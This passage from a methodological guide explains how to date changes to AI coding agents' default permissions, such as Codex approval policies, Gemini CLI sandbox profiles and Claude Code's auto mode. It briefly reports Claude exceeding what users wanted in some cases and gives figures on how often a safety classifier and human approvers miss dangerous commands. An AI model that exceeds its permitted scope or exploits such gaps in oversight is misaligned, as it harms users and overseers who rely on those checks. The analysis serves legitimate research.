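The opposite mistake is to record a change in the program when a developer has only corrected its description. Until July 2026, Google's documentation described the default macOS sandbox profile, `permissive-open`, as allowing everything except writes outside the project. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026) reports that the new text correctly describes the profile as denying operations by default, then allowing writes in the project folder, broad reading of files and outbound network access.

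Two snapshots from either side of that release would look like a stricter default. Google's own release notes encourage the same reading, because they list the work under security and describe it as having "aligned macOS Seatbelt profiles with the deny-default model". Seatbelt is the macOS sandbox, and its profiles are files ending in `.sb`, so a comparison of the two releases shows whether Google changed them:

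```
git diff --stat v0.52.0 v0.53.0 -- '*.sb' docs
```

If only files under `docs` appear, the default stayed the same and the older snapshots were wrong about it all along.

Documentation can also run ahead of the program. Google's configuration reference recommends a schema file that lets code editors suggest settings, and links to the copy on the main branch. Changes arrive there before they reach the stable version, so the editor may suggest a setting, or display a default, that the installed program doesn't have yet. Reading the documentation at a release tag avoids this:

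```
git grep -h -A 4 'security.folderTrust.enabled' v0.54.0 -- docs
```

### Recommendations and examples that look like defaults

OpenAI's approvals page has a section called "Defaults and recommendations", but it is hard to tell which settings are defaults and which are recommendations. For a folder under version control, OpenAI writes that Codex "recommends" a writable project folder with `on-request` approvals. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI calls `workspace-write` the "default" sandbox mode and lists it in the table of combinations as needing no flags. But OpenAI also warns that Codex may start in `read-only` until the user trusts the folder.

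The code explained earlier reconciles these statements. A user has `read-only` before answering and gets `workspace-write` after accepting the recommendation. A researcher who copied only the word "default" would record `workspace-write` as the setting before the user chooses, when it is the result of that choice.

Sample settings files are a poor guide to defaults because they are meant to show what users can change. One in Google's configuration guide sets `tools.sandbox` to `docker` and makes Gemini CLI disregard `.gitignore` files. The generated tables list no default for `tools.sandbox` and show that Gemini CLI respects `.gitignore` files by default. OpenAI's sample file turns on network access in a section marked optional, although network access is off by default.

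Comments in such files can also mislead. OpenAI labelled its sample with the `untrusted` policy "Always ask for approval mode", but explained on the same page that Codex automatically ran known-safe read-only commands under that policy.

### How to rank the documents

The table runs from the strongest evidence about a default to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
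| A published version, run with empty settings | The effective default in the situation tested | Researchers apply the result to other products or platforms |
| Code at a release tag | Built-in values and the rules that modify them | The reader overlooks a rule in another file |
| Generated reference tables, and accepted values in built-in help | Built-in values and options in one version | They omit values that the program computes when it runs |
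| Pull-request descriptions, release notes and advisories | What the developers meant to change, and in which release | Short or ambiguous wording |
| Hand-written manuals, README files and descriptions in built-in help | What a user could have read at the time | Old sentences survive, and advice looks like fact |
| Third-party guides without tests | Leads to check | They repeat and add to other people's errors |

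Whether the documentation or the code takes precedence depends on the research question. In a study of what users could have known about an agent, the manual takes precedence, even where it is wrong.

**Generated tables** are especially useful for finding changes that nobody announced. In the fork's copy of Google's reference, `experimental.enableAgents`, which lets Gemini CLI hand work to sub-agents, is off and carries a warning that sub-agents run in YOLO mode. By 14 August 2026, the setting was on by default and the warning had gone. The tables don't show whether sub-agents had started asking for approval by then, which would determine how much the new default allowed. To list every such difference between two releases, compare the schema files:

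```
defaults() {
  git show "$1:schemas/settings.schema.json" |
    jq -r 'paths as $p | select($p[-1] == "default") |
      "\($p[:-1] | map(select(. != "properties")) | join(".")) = \(getpath($p) | tojson)"'
}
diff <(defaults v0.28.0) <(defaults v0.54.0)
```

A setting can exist even if it's missing from a generated table. Google's settings page lists only what appears in the program's settings menu, so it omits `tools.allowed`, a list of tools that may run without asking. The script also generates only part of the configuration reference. People write the sample file and the explanations of environment variables by hand, outside the markers.

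Unlike a website, **README files** are in git with the code, so `git show TAG:README.md` returns the text that accompanied a particular version. That text may have been wrong even then, but nobody can have updated it since. A README copied into a fork is less reliable because it may describe the original program.

**Built-in help** rarely falls behind the program in its list of accepted values, because the list comes from the code that checks them. The prose descriptions beside it can fall behind, as the one for Codex's `--full-auto` did. The list also covers only the flag, not the settings file. The help in Codex 0.149.1 lists `on-request` and `never` as the possible values of `-a`, but Crosley notes a third form, `granular`, which users can set in the settings file to choose which kinds of request reach them.

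### How third-party guides spread errors

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a guide dated 31 August 2026, explains how to replace settings that OpenAI had removed. For automated jobs, it recommends this command:

```
codex exec --sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never "refactor the auth module"
```

Six days earlier, Crosley had tried `--ask-for-approval` with `codex exec` on version 0.149.1, and the program rejected it as an unexpected argument. The flag belongs to the interactive program. With `codex exec`, the user has to write `-c approval_policy=never` instead. The guide cites Crosley's article as a source, so its author had the correction available. OpenAI could have added the flag in the days between, but the guide reports no test, and one line checks it:

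```
npx -y @openai/codex@0.150.0 exec --help | grep ask-for-approval
```

This error is easy to notice because the command fails, but a mistake in the guide's section on command rules is harder to spot. The section states that Codex uses the first rule that matches a command. According to OpenAI's documentation, as Crosley quotes it, Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule. Suppose a user allows all `git` commands in one rule and requires a prompt for `git push` in the next. Codex would push without asking if the guide were right, but under the method OpenAI describes, it would ask first.

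The guide also suggests an `allow` rule for `cargo check`, which it treats as a harmless read-only command. OpenAI defines `allow` as running the command outside the sandbox without a prompt, so the rule would remove the sandbox restriction, which the guide doesn't mention.

Crosley's article is also a third-party guide, but it separates what he tested from what he took from documents. He tested the error messages himself, but his description of what `on-request` allows comes from the OpenAI page that he had just shown to be partly out of date. He leaves open what happens when an old session saved under `untrusted` is resumed after the update. One article can therefore contain evidence from several rows of the table, so the ranking applies to individual claims.

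The sentence about folder trust being off by default also appears, in nearly identical wording, in Mintlify's *Trusted Folders* and in the *Trusted Folders* manual for Qwen Code, an agent derived from Gemini CLI. These are therefore copies of one statement, not independent confirmations. The statement could be true of Qwen Code, because its developers maintain their own code and may have kept the older value. Checking this would require a separate search of their repository.

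### Testing a documentary claim

Before using a sentence from any document as evidence of a default, a researcher should establish which version, product and platform it covers, and whether its author states a fact or gives advice. The answers for some of the claims above show how much is usually missing:

| Claim | Version | Product | Platform | Fact or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Codex supported WSL1 through 0.114 | 0.114 and 0.115 | Codex run locally | Windows with WSL1 | Fact |
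| OpenAI: writable folder with `on-request` for projects under version control | Not given | Codex run locally | Not given | Advice |
| Google: folder trust is "disabled by default" | Not given | Gemini CLI | Not given | Fact, but wrong by July 2026 |
| Google: `security.folderTrust.enabled` is `true` | Not given; the tag supplies it | Gemini CLI | Not given | Fact about the built-in value |
| *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*: use `codex exec --ask-for-approval never` | Around 0.150 | `codex exec` | Not given | Advice; the flag fails on 0.149.1 |

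Only the first claim can date a change without further work. WSL1 is an older way of running Linux programs on Windows, and OpenAI explains that Codex stopped supporting it in 0.115, when the Linux sandbox moved to a different tool. npm supplies the dates of both versions:

```
npm view @openai/codex time --json | grep -E '"0\.11[45]\.0"'
```

When a claim lacks a version, the date of the archived copy only narrows the possibilities to the versions available that day. The researcher can run the oldest and newest of these. If both behave as described, the claim probably holds for the versions in between. If neither does, the sentence still belongs in the record as evidence of what users were told, alongside the tested behaviour.

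## Agents whose code is closed, with Claude Code as the example

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source code, so researchers can't trace a default permission to a line of code or date a change by its commit. But the changelog, documentation, announcements and published program are enough to reconstruct most of the changes to Claude Code's default permissions since 2025, and often to date them to within a few days. The date and version number of the largest change, in August 2026, come from different documents.

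The changelog does have a git history. Anthropic keeps it in a public repository, and Anthropic generates the changelog page on its website from that file. These commands list every commit that added, edited or removed a line about auto mode:

```
gh repo clone anthropics/claude-code && cd claude-code
git log -p --format='%cI %h' -G'[Aa]uto mode' -- CHANGELOG.md
```

The file is more useful than the web page. In April, Anthropic still printed both the date and the version number of each release, but by November 2026 the page gave only the date and collapsed long lists of fixes. The fixes matter because some affect permissions. Version 2.1.113, for example, fixed a flaw that let some commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt.

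### From asking to auto mode

In October 2025 Claude Code still asked before editing files or running commands, as it had in May. The exception, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), was that it analysed each command and ran those it recognised as safe, such as `echo` and `cat`, without asking. Anthropic has kept adjusting this exception, in changes so small that only the changelog records them. Version 2.1.111, from 16 April 2026, stopped prompting for read-only commands with wildcards, such as `ls *.ts`. In July, Claude Code started prompting for some `docker` commands that it had previously run without asking.

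The October post also introduced a sandboxed command tool, which users had to turn on. Inside the sandbox, a command could write only to the project folder and reach only approved internet hosts, so Claude Code needed to ask for permission less often. The post is a weak source for details because it still contains drafting marks, including a placeholder for a missing link. Its date, 8 October, may be the date of a draft. It also gives the sandbox command as `claude --sandbox`, whereas in Anthropic's later documentation, users type `/sandbox` during a session.

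In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode as another option. In this mode, Claude Code acts without routine prompts while a second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which file reads, searches and edits inside the project went ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine went to the classifier unless one of the user's own rules already allowed them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stopped and asked the user. Headless runs ended at that point because no user was there to respond.

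Anthropic then extended auto mode to more people. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode for the Team plan on 24 March, and a later note gives 10 July as the date it became "generally available". This meant that everyone could now choose auto mode, not that it had become the default. A changelog entry from 3 July announces a change of the "default" permission mode to "Manual", but this was only the renaming described earlier.

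| Date | Version | Change | Effect for a user who had set nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 25 May 2025 | Not given | Documentation describes approval for edits and commands | Starting point: Claude Code asks |
| October 2025 | Not given | Sandboxed command tool | None: new option |
| 24 March 2026 | 2.1.83 to 2.1.85 | Auto mode on the Team plan | None: new option |
| 16 April 2026 | 2.1.111 | Auto mode on the Max plan | None from auto mode; slightly fewer prompts for read-only commands |
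| 18–22 May 2026 | 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 | Auto mode on the Pro plan | None |
| 1–5 June 2026 | 2.1.158 | Auto mode through three cloud providers | None |
| 3 July 2026 | 2.1.200 | `default` mode labelled "Manual" | None |
| 14 August 2026 (announced) | 2.1.228; 2.1.233 on native Windows | Auto mode becomes the default on Pro, Max and Team | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode |
| 25–28 September 2026 | 2.1.283 | Same default on all other plans and providers | Terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode |
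| 29 September 2026 | Not given | Some headless runs follow | They start in auto mode |
| 16 October 2026 | 2.1.302 | Anthropic reverses the headless change | They start in Manual mode again |

The version ranges for spring 2026 come from Anthropic's weekly digests, including *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* and *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*. Anthropic gives the exact version for the cloud providers and notes that users had to set an environment variable first.

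Auto mode has changed since its launch, so "starts in auto mode" can mean different permissions on different dates. The classifier first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and moved to Sonnet 5 in July. On 23 September, Anthropic also began making read-only and sandboxed shell commands wait for a check when its servers do the checking.

### Dating the August switch

No single document gives the date, the version and the people affected:

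| Document | Date of the switch | Version | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 7 August | 14 August | None | Headless runs and sessions with telemetry off |
| Weekly digest, 3–7 August | 14 August | Only that week's releases, 2.1.220 to 2.1.224 | The version that brought the change |
| Weekly digest, 10–14 August | None | That week's releases, 2.1.225 to 2.1.233 | The switch itself |
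| Changelog page, August entries | None | None | The switch itself, unless it is among the collapsed items |
| Documentation, 23 September | None | 2.1.228; 2.1.233 on native Windows | The date |

The first digest is the most likely to mislead, because Anthropic listed the upcoming default under the releases of 3–7 August. Someone who relied on that heading would attribute the change to version 2.1.224 or earlier, but the built-in default was still Manual in all those versions.

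The changelog refers to the switch only indirectly. On 11 August Anthropic removed an outdated remark about cost from the notice that Pro, Max and Team users saw when they first used auto mode. On 28 August it changed the timing of "the auto-mode default offer", apparently the one-time question for people who had already chosen another mode. The changelog records the default changing for other plans in September, but never records the change for Pro, Max and Team.

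The version and the date also fit together in an unexpected way. Version 2.1.224 belongs to the week ending 7 August. The changelog entry for 14 August reverses a change from 2.1.232 that appears under 13 August. Version 2.1.228 therefore came out between those dates, before the switch. npm's publication times can confirm this:

```
npm view @anthropic-ai/claude-code time --json | grep -E '"2\.1\.(228|233|283|302)"'
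```

Many users therefore probably had the version of Claude Code they needed some days before their default changed. According to Anthropic's September documentation, the default depended partly on feature flags, which are settings that Claude Code downloads from Anthropic's servers, and a session that couldn't fetch them started in Manual mode. This suggests that Anthropic released the code first and later turned on the new default from its servers, which a vendor can do without releasing a new version.

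The package can't prove that the switch happened on 14 August, because the announcement and the digest both predate that day and record only a plan. The entry of 28 August suggests that Anthropic had made the switch by then, and the September documentation shows that it had done so by 23 September. A careful record would give 14 August as the announced date.

### Who was left out

In August the new default applied to Pro, Max and Team subscribers in a terminal or in VS Code. Besides Enterprise sessions and headless runs, it left out:

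- people who paid through a Claude Console API key
- sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS
- programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK
- sessions that had feature-flag fetching turned off, for example because telemetry was off

The same Pro subscriber could have had auto mode as the default in the terminal and Manual mode as the default in a script that called `claude -p`, the headless command. The desktop app and claude.ai had their own rules.

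According to Anthropic (2026), users who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted the one-time offer, and a default set by a user's organisation didn't change.

The announcement's headline names a fourth plan, Ultra, but neither the paragraph that gives the starting date nor the documentation of 23 September does. On 9 November Anthropic updated several messages in Claude Code to "name Ultra alongside Pro and Max", and its documentation of 24 November includes Ultra. Anthropic therefore probably added the plan to the headline months after publication without changing the date of 7 August. Archived captures could show when, but until someone checks them, the headline isn't good evidence about Ultra subscribers in August.

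Anthropic extended the default in late September, in two steps according to the changelog. On 25 September, interactive sessions through outside providers, or with telemetry off, began to start in auto mode. The 28 September entry extends this to "every plan and provider". Anthropic's documentation of 24 November instead attributes the whole change to version 2.1.283. Cross-references in the changelog date that version to 25 September, because that day's entry reverses a change made the day before in 2.1.282. The sources therefore disagree by three days for Enterprise plans and API keys, whose change can only be dated to between 25 and 28 September. Organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, which is for US health data, still start in Manual mode.

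The documentation is weaker still on headless runs. On 29 September Anthropic made `claude -p` start in auto mode for people who used outside providers or had telemetry off, and on 16 October it reversed the change. The documentation's tables of defaults list Manual mode for headless runs on both 23 September and 24 November, so someone who compared only those tables would miss the 17 days when some automated jobs ran under a different default. The November page mentions the earlier behaviour in a sentence about versions before 2.1.302, but gives no dates.

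### How a true sentence becomes false evidence

Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode opens with "By default, Claude Code asks users for approval before running commands or modifying files." This was accurate at publication, but it became wrong in August for Pro subscribers using a terminal, and in late September for nearly everyone who used Claude Code interactively.

The post's text gives no date, but it presents auto mode as new, so it can't be much older than the launch on 24 March 2026. It also describes the classifier as running on Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic replaced on 14 July. The sentence is therefore evidence about the default in spring or early summer 2026.

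A web search in December 2026 returns the sentence, in the present tense, on Anthropic's site. An archived copy makes the problem worse, because a November snapshot seems to show that the old default was still in force that month. The methods for archived documentation depend on the publisher trying to keep a page current, but companies rarely revise old blog posts. A post should count as evidence for the day its author wrote it, whatever the date of the copy.

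The sentence is still partly true because headless runs start in Manual mode. However, they deny an action that needs approval if nothing has been set up to approve it.

Partial updates cause similar problems. Anthropic added a note to the August announcement on 22 October, but the text below it still describes auto mode as opt-in for Enterprise, nearly a month after the changelog listed it as the default there. In the note, Anthropic promises Enterprise administrators an email "before auto mode becomes the default for their organizations", which seems to contradict the changelog as well. But the note begins with "most Claude apps", so it may be about programs other than Claude Code.

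### What the default meant in practice

The announcement reports that while Claude Code still prompted for permission, users approved 97 per cent of the prompts and started 25 per cent of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic published these data about its own product in support of replacing the prompts. It gives no sample size for either figure. The engineering post puts the approval rate at 93 per cent, but a reader can't tell whether approval had become more common without knowing how the two samples differ.

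The second figure matters more for a history of defaults. If a quarter of interactive sessions began in the least restrictive mode, Claude Code did not ask before running commands in those sessions, even though it asked by default. Saved rules widened this gap between the default and actual use. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run almost anything by writing it as a Python program. The 97 per cent figure therefore excludes actions for which a rule or a bypass had already removed the prompt.

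It is also hard to call the August change a loosening for everyone, because auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. After the change, the classifier reviewed Python commands that had previously run unchecked for users with the Python rule and no saved mode, although Claude Code asked these users about other things less often.

A prompt is also a weak limit if people approve it without reading. Anthropic paid for an experiment in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. The classifier's results also depend heavily on the test. In the engineering post, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone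 further than the user wanted.

### Inspecting the published package

Until April 2026 the npm package contained Claude Code as bundled JavaScript, which researchers can search for setting names just as they can with Gemini CLI. This prints the text around each mention of the setting for the starting mode:

```
npm pack @anthropic-ai/claude-code@2.1.112
mkdir old && tar -xzf anthropic-ai-claude-code-2.1.112.tgz -C old
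grep -rhoE '.{0,80}defaultMode.{0,120}' old
```

The `-o` option matters because a bundled file may have thousands of characters on one line. The result may include the value that applies when `defaultMode` is missing. If the build tool has put that value in a variable with a shortened name, finding it requires a search for that variable, which is slow but possible.

Version 2.1.113, from 17 April, replaced the JavaScript with a native program, a file of machine instructions for one type of computer. npm now installs it as a separate package for each platform, and this command lists them:

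```
npm view @anthropic-ai/claude-code@2.1.113 optionalDependencies
```

A native program may still contain readable text, so a search can show whether a version includes a named setting. The documentation dates `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL`, which selects the classifier's model, to 2.1.302. With one of the listed names in place of `PLATFORM-PACKAGE`, this loop checks that claim:

```
for v in 2.1.293 2.1.302; do
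  mkdir "$v"
  tar -xzf "$(npm pack --silent "PLATFORM-PACKAGE@$v")" -C "$v"
  for s in bypassPermissions CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL; do
    grep -rqaF "$s" "$v" && echo "$v has $s" || echo "$v lacks $s"
  done
done
```

The first string is a control, since both versions have that mode. If the search can't find it, the program stores its text in compressed or encoded form, and failing to find the second string isn't evidence that the setting is missing. A successful search shows only that a setting exists in the file, and developers often ship code for a feature weeks before they turn it on. Finding the rule that chooses between Manual and auto mode would require reverse engineering, and even that wouldn't recover the value a flag on Anthropic's servers had in August.

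Running the program avoids part of this problem. With telemetry off, Claude Code doesn't fetch feature flags and falls back on the values built into that version, which stay the same however long ago Anthropic released it. That makes the change of 25 September testable:

```
for v in 2.1.282 2.1.283; do
  CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR=$(mktemp -d) DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 DISABLE_UPDATES=1 \
    npx -y "@anthropic-ai/claude-code@$v"
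done
```

Each run needs a login and a model that supports auto mode, and the status bar then shows the starting mode. If the documentation is right, 2.1.282 should start in Manual mode and 2.1.283 in auto mode. If both start in Manual mode, Anthropic may have turned auto mode off from its servers that day, so the test is worth repeating before concluding that the documentation is wrong. The same test can't reproduce the August switch, because 2.1.228 starts in Manual mode with telemetry off and receives Anthropic's current flags with telemetry on.

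## Combining the sources into one dated record

A structured record for each change keeps the evidence together with the conclusion. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August 2026, for example, it put the date in an announcement and the version numbers in its manual. A researcher who records only "auto mode became the default, August 2026" loses most of that evidence, and nobody else can check the claim.

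### What goes into a record

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Agent and product | For example, Cline's command-line program, as distinct from its editor extension |
| Platform | The operating systems on which someone has confirmed the change |
| User group | Who got the change, such as new users or subscribers to one plan |
| Old and new value | What the agent may do, in words, with the setting's name at the time |
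| Kind of event | New option, renaming, changed built-in value, removal, or same value with a new meaning |
| Dates | Merge, release and documentation, each with its earliest and latest possible time |
| Evidence | Commit identifier, package version or snapshot address for each date, and the command used |
| Confidence grade | A to D |

"Not tested" is a better entry than an empty platform field, which doesn't tell a reader whether the change applied everywhere or nobody looked. The record should also include the commands used, since two programs can produce different results from the same git history. Hoess and colleagues found that in some projects, the developers identified by their two mining programs overlapped by no more than 60 per cent.

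The grade describes how sure the researcher is that the change happened as recorded. The interval shows how precisely the change is dated, so even a well-tested change can have an interval of two months.

| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A | A researcher has run, or read the code of, a version on each side of the change, and no source conflicts |
| B | A researcher has done this on one side, and the developer's own description covers the other |
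| C | The developer has described the change, but no researcher has checked it |
| D | Only third parties describe the change, or the sources conflict |

### Combining the bounds

Most evidence gives only one end of an interval. If a version published on 3 March still has the old default, the change came out after 3 March. If a version published on 24 March has the new one, the change was out by then. To combine the evidence, take the latest of the "after" dates and the earliest of the "by" dates. In symbols, if the lower bounds are *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on, and the upper bounds are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the true date *t* satisfies

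max(*l*₁, *l*₂, …) ≤ *t* ≤ min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …)

The rule works only if every bound concerns the same event. The date of one event can sometimes bound the date of another. Developers normally merge a change before they release it, so a merge date is a lower bound for the release date, and a release date is an upper bound for the merge date. The release date is also a lower bound for when users could install the change. Documentation may change before or after any of these events, so its date doesn't bound theirs.

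In this invented example, an agent stops asking before it runs commands:

| Evidence | Date | Bound on the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4.0 published; it asks | 3 March | After 3 March |
| Change merged | 9 March | Not before 9 March |
| A user complains that the agent ran a command without asking | 19 March | By 19 March |
| Version 1.6.0 published; it doesn't ask | 24 March | By 24 March |
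| Snapshot of the manual with the old text | 21 March | None |
| Snapshot of the manual with the new text | 2 April | None |

The two versions alone date the change's release to within 21 days. The merge and the complaint narrow this to ten days, from 9 to 19 March. The package registry can then give the exact date, because the change must have been released when some version was published. Suppose the developer published only one version in those ten days, 1.5.0 on 16 March, and later removed it from the registry. Nobody can run that version any more, but it must have contained the change, so the release date is 16 March.

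If a researcher mistook the snapshots for evidence about the release, the release would have to fall after 21 March and no later than 19 March, which is impossible. A contradiction like this means either that one source is wrong or that the researcher has confused two events. Here the researcher would have confused the release with the change to the manual, which happened between 21 March and 2 April.

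The same thing can happen with real sources. Anthropic's digest *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) listed auto mode as the default a week early, so it gives an upper bound for when the change was announced, but not for when it took effect.

If the bounds do concern one event and still conflict, the weakest evidence is the first to recheck. If the complaint in the example had appeared to date from 5 March, four days before the merge, the user might have turned on automatic approval themselves, or the researcher might have misread 3 May as 5 March.

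A non-empty intersection can still be wrong, because only two pieces of evidence determine its ends, and a mistaken date is more likely than a correct one to be the most extreme. Removing each of the two in turn shows how much the result depends on it. Without the complaint, the interval runs from 9 to 24 March and contains two versions, 1.5.0 and 1.6.0. The date of 16 March therefore depends on one user's report, and the record should include that fact.

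### A real record: Codex and the `untrusted` policy

OpenAI's removal of the `untrusted` approval policy is unusually well documented. In *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, Crosley dates the merge of the change, #39630, to 20 August 2026 UTC. Tech Dev Notes, a tracker that compares successive versions, lists the removal among the changes from alpha.3 in *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) and dates the new version to 10:17 UTC the same day. If OpenAI built that version from merged code, the merge happened between midnight and 10:17 UTC.

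The tracker alone would give a wider interval. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.1* (2026) lists the earlier version at 02:17 UTC on 19 August, 32 hours before alpha.4. Even that lower end is uncertain, because a tracker may list a version some time after its publication, so a listing time that is a valid upper bound can't safely serve as a lower one.

The pull request needs two records because it affected two groups of users in different ways:

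| Field | Removal of the option | Folders marked untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and product | Codex CLI | Codex CLI |
| Platform | Not stated | Not tested |
| User group | People who had set `approval_policy = "untrusted"` | People who had set no policy, in folders they had marked untrusted |
| Old value | Runs known-safe commands and asks before others | Runs known-safe commands and asks before others |
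| New value | Stops with an error | Asks before every command unless a written rule allows it |
| Kind of event | Removal | Same folder setting, new meaning |
| Merged | 20 August 2026, 00:00–10:17 UTC | 20 August 2026, 00:00–10:17 UTC |
| Released | 20 August 2026, in 0.149.0 | 20 August 2026, in 0.149.0 |
| Documented | After 25 August 2026; latest date unknown | Not searched |
| Evidence | #39630; Crosley's test of 0.149.1; Tech Dev Notes' comparison | OpenAI's description of #39630 |
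| Grade | B | C |

The removal gets a B because Crosley tested only the behavior after the change. Running 0.148.0 with the old flag would raise the grade to an A. The second record gets a C because Crosley quotes OpenAI's description of the new rule but reports no test of it. That record matters more for a history of defaults because it covers people who had never chosen an approval policy.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* gives the same release date, but it relies on Crosley for the change, so it adds nothing to either grade.

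### What each source is good for

| Source | Coverage | Typical precision | Characteristic gap | Characteristic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git history | Open agents, since the first public commit | Seconds, for the right kind of date | Earlier private work and settings on the vendor's servers | Moved or imported code looks new |
| Packages | Most published versions, open or closed | Seconds | Values that the program downloads when it runs | Code for a feature may ship before the feature is on |
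| Release notes | Changes the developer chose to mention | A day | Quiet changes to defaults | A copied fix appears under a later version |
| Advisories | Defaults that someone reported as a security flaw | An exact version | Deliberate loosening | Defaults seem only to get stricter |
| Current documentation | Nearly all agents | Only "by today" | Past values | Old sentences and advice look like current defaults |
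| Archived documentation | Pages that an archive visited | Hours to months | Defaults that lasted only a short time | The date of the text passes for the date of the change |
| Third-party guides | Whatever interested the author | The day of writing | Less popular products | Copied errors look like confirmation |

Pairing sources is most useful when they have different gaps. Release notes and the manual may both omit a change that the developer considered minor, so checking the manual as well as the release notes adds little. Running the published versions could reveal that change.

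### Estimating how many changes are missing

Even a careful history will omit some changes, and the overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how many. Suppose one researcher searches an agent's code and finds 20 changes to its defaults, and another searches the documentation and finds 12. Ten changes are on both lists, so together they have found 22.

The code search found 10 of the 12 changes on the documentation list, or 83 per cent. If it was equally good at finding all other changes, its 20 finds are 83 per cent of the total. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts and *m* for the overlap, the estimated total is

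*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 12 / 10 = 24

This suggests that both researchers missed two changes. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two authors looking for papers for a literature survey, which is close to the problem here.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Chapman's estimator, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of 23.8 with a standard error of 1.9. Anywhere from zero to about six changes could plausibly be missing.

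The result also depends on matching the two lists correctly. If the researchers failed to recognise two of the shared changes, perhaps because OpenAI had renamed the setting in between, they would count an overlap of 8 and believe they had found 24 of 30 changes. Recording the product, both values and the dates for each change makes such matches easier to spot.

The larger problem is that the searches have to be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* defines this as one searcher's finding an item having no effect on the other's chance of finding it. Documentation written from the code breaks this condition. A developer who makes a prominent change to the code usually describes it in the manual too, while a small change inside a large commit may be hard to find in either place.

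Suppose the agent had 40 changes, 24 of them prominent and 16 so obscure that neither search could find them. The code search finds 20 of the prominent changes, and the documentation search finds 12. By chance alone, the expected overlap is 20 × 12 / 24, or 10. The formula again gives 24, which omits all 16 obscure changes. The result is therefore best read as a minimum when one source derives from the other.

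The estimate can also be too high if the searches find different kinds of changes. Advisories mostly record defaults becoming stricter, while announcements often promote changes that reduce prompts, so lists drawn from the two would overlap very little.

Readers can repeat the calculation if a published history gives three numbers, which here are 10 changes found only in the code, 2 found only in the documentation and 10 found in both. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which considers two inspectors looking for faults, notes that a breakdown by item adds nothing to these totals. That holds when each inspector is equally good on every item. For agents, it would be safer to count changes in open and closed products separately, because searching the code works far better on the open ones.

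### When two people classify the same changes

Researchers may agree that a line of code changed but disagree about what kind of event it was. To find out how often this happens, two people should classify the same changes separately before discussing them.

The simplest measure is the share on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. Suppose two people sort 50 commits by whether each one changed a default. Both answer "no" for 40 and "yes" for 5, and they disagree about the other 5, so they agree on 90 per cent. One of them answered "yes" 8 times and the other 7 times. If they had given those answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 74 per cent, because "no" is so common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

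κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.61 shows more clearly than the 90 per cent agreement rate that the pair need clearer definitions.

Tao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for classifying edits to privacy policies, almost the same as their raw agreement of 92.8 per cent. The figures are close because the edits fell into many categories, so chance agreement was unlikely. The researchers add that most edits were additions and often came in groups, which made them easier to classify. The same could happen in a history of agent defaults. If one commit renames ten settings, two people will probably agree on all ten, and the kappa will overstate how well they agree on difficult cases.

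Unclear categories can cause more disagreement than careless work. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) examined 100 cases in which language models had disagreed with human labels for commits, code reviews and other material. The human label was clearly right in only 17. In 40, the definitions allowed more than one answer, and in another 37, the evidence favoured changing the human label. Many of those 37 labels came from an earlier study in which people had judged review comments without seeing the surrounding discussion.

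So both people need the same evidence and written rules for ambiguous cases. For example, the Codex commit that renamed `unless-allow-listed` to `untrusted` also removed another approval value. Without a rule, one person might record only the renaming and the other only the removal. The simplest rule is to record each effect separately.

### Open agents as stand-ins for closed ones

Four of the five agents used as examples (Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenHands) have public code, but their histories can't show everything that a closed agent does. Their defaults vary by platform, folder trust and product. Someone who studied only these four would have little reason to expect a default that depends on the user's subscription plan and on a setting the vendor controls from its servers, as Claude Code's did in August 2026.

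Uneven evidence also distorts comparisons between agents. A researcher will usually find more changes in an open-source agent because there is more to search, and could wrongly conclude that open-source agents change their defaults more often. A fair comparison uses only sources that exist for every agent, such as published packages and archived documentation, even though this excludes the best evidence about the open-source ones.

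Tao and colleagues followed this approach, with some exceptions, by collecting the same type of document from each company. They began with 19 companies and kept 11, excluding those whose models weren't widely used internationally or whose privacy documents weren't in English. They also left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover far more than AI.

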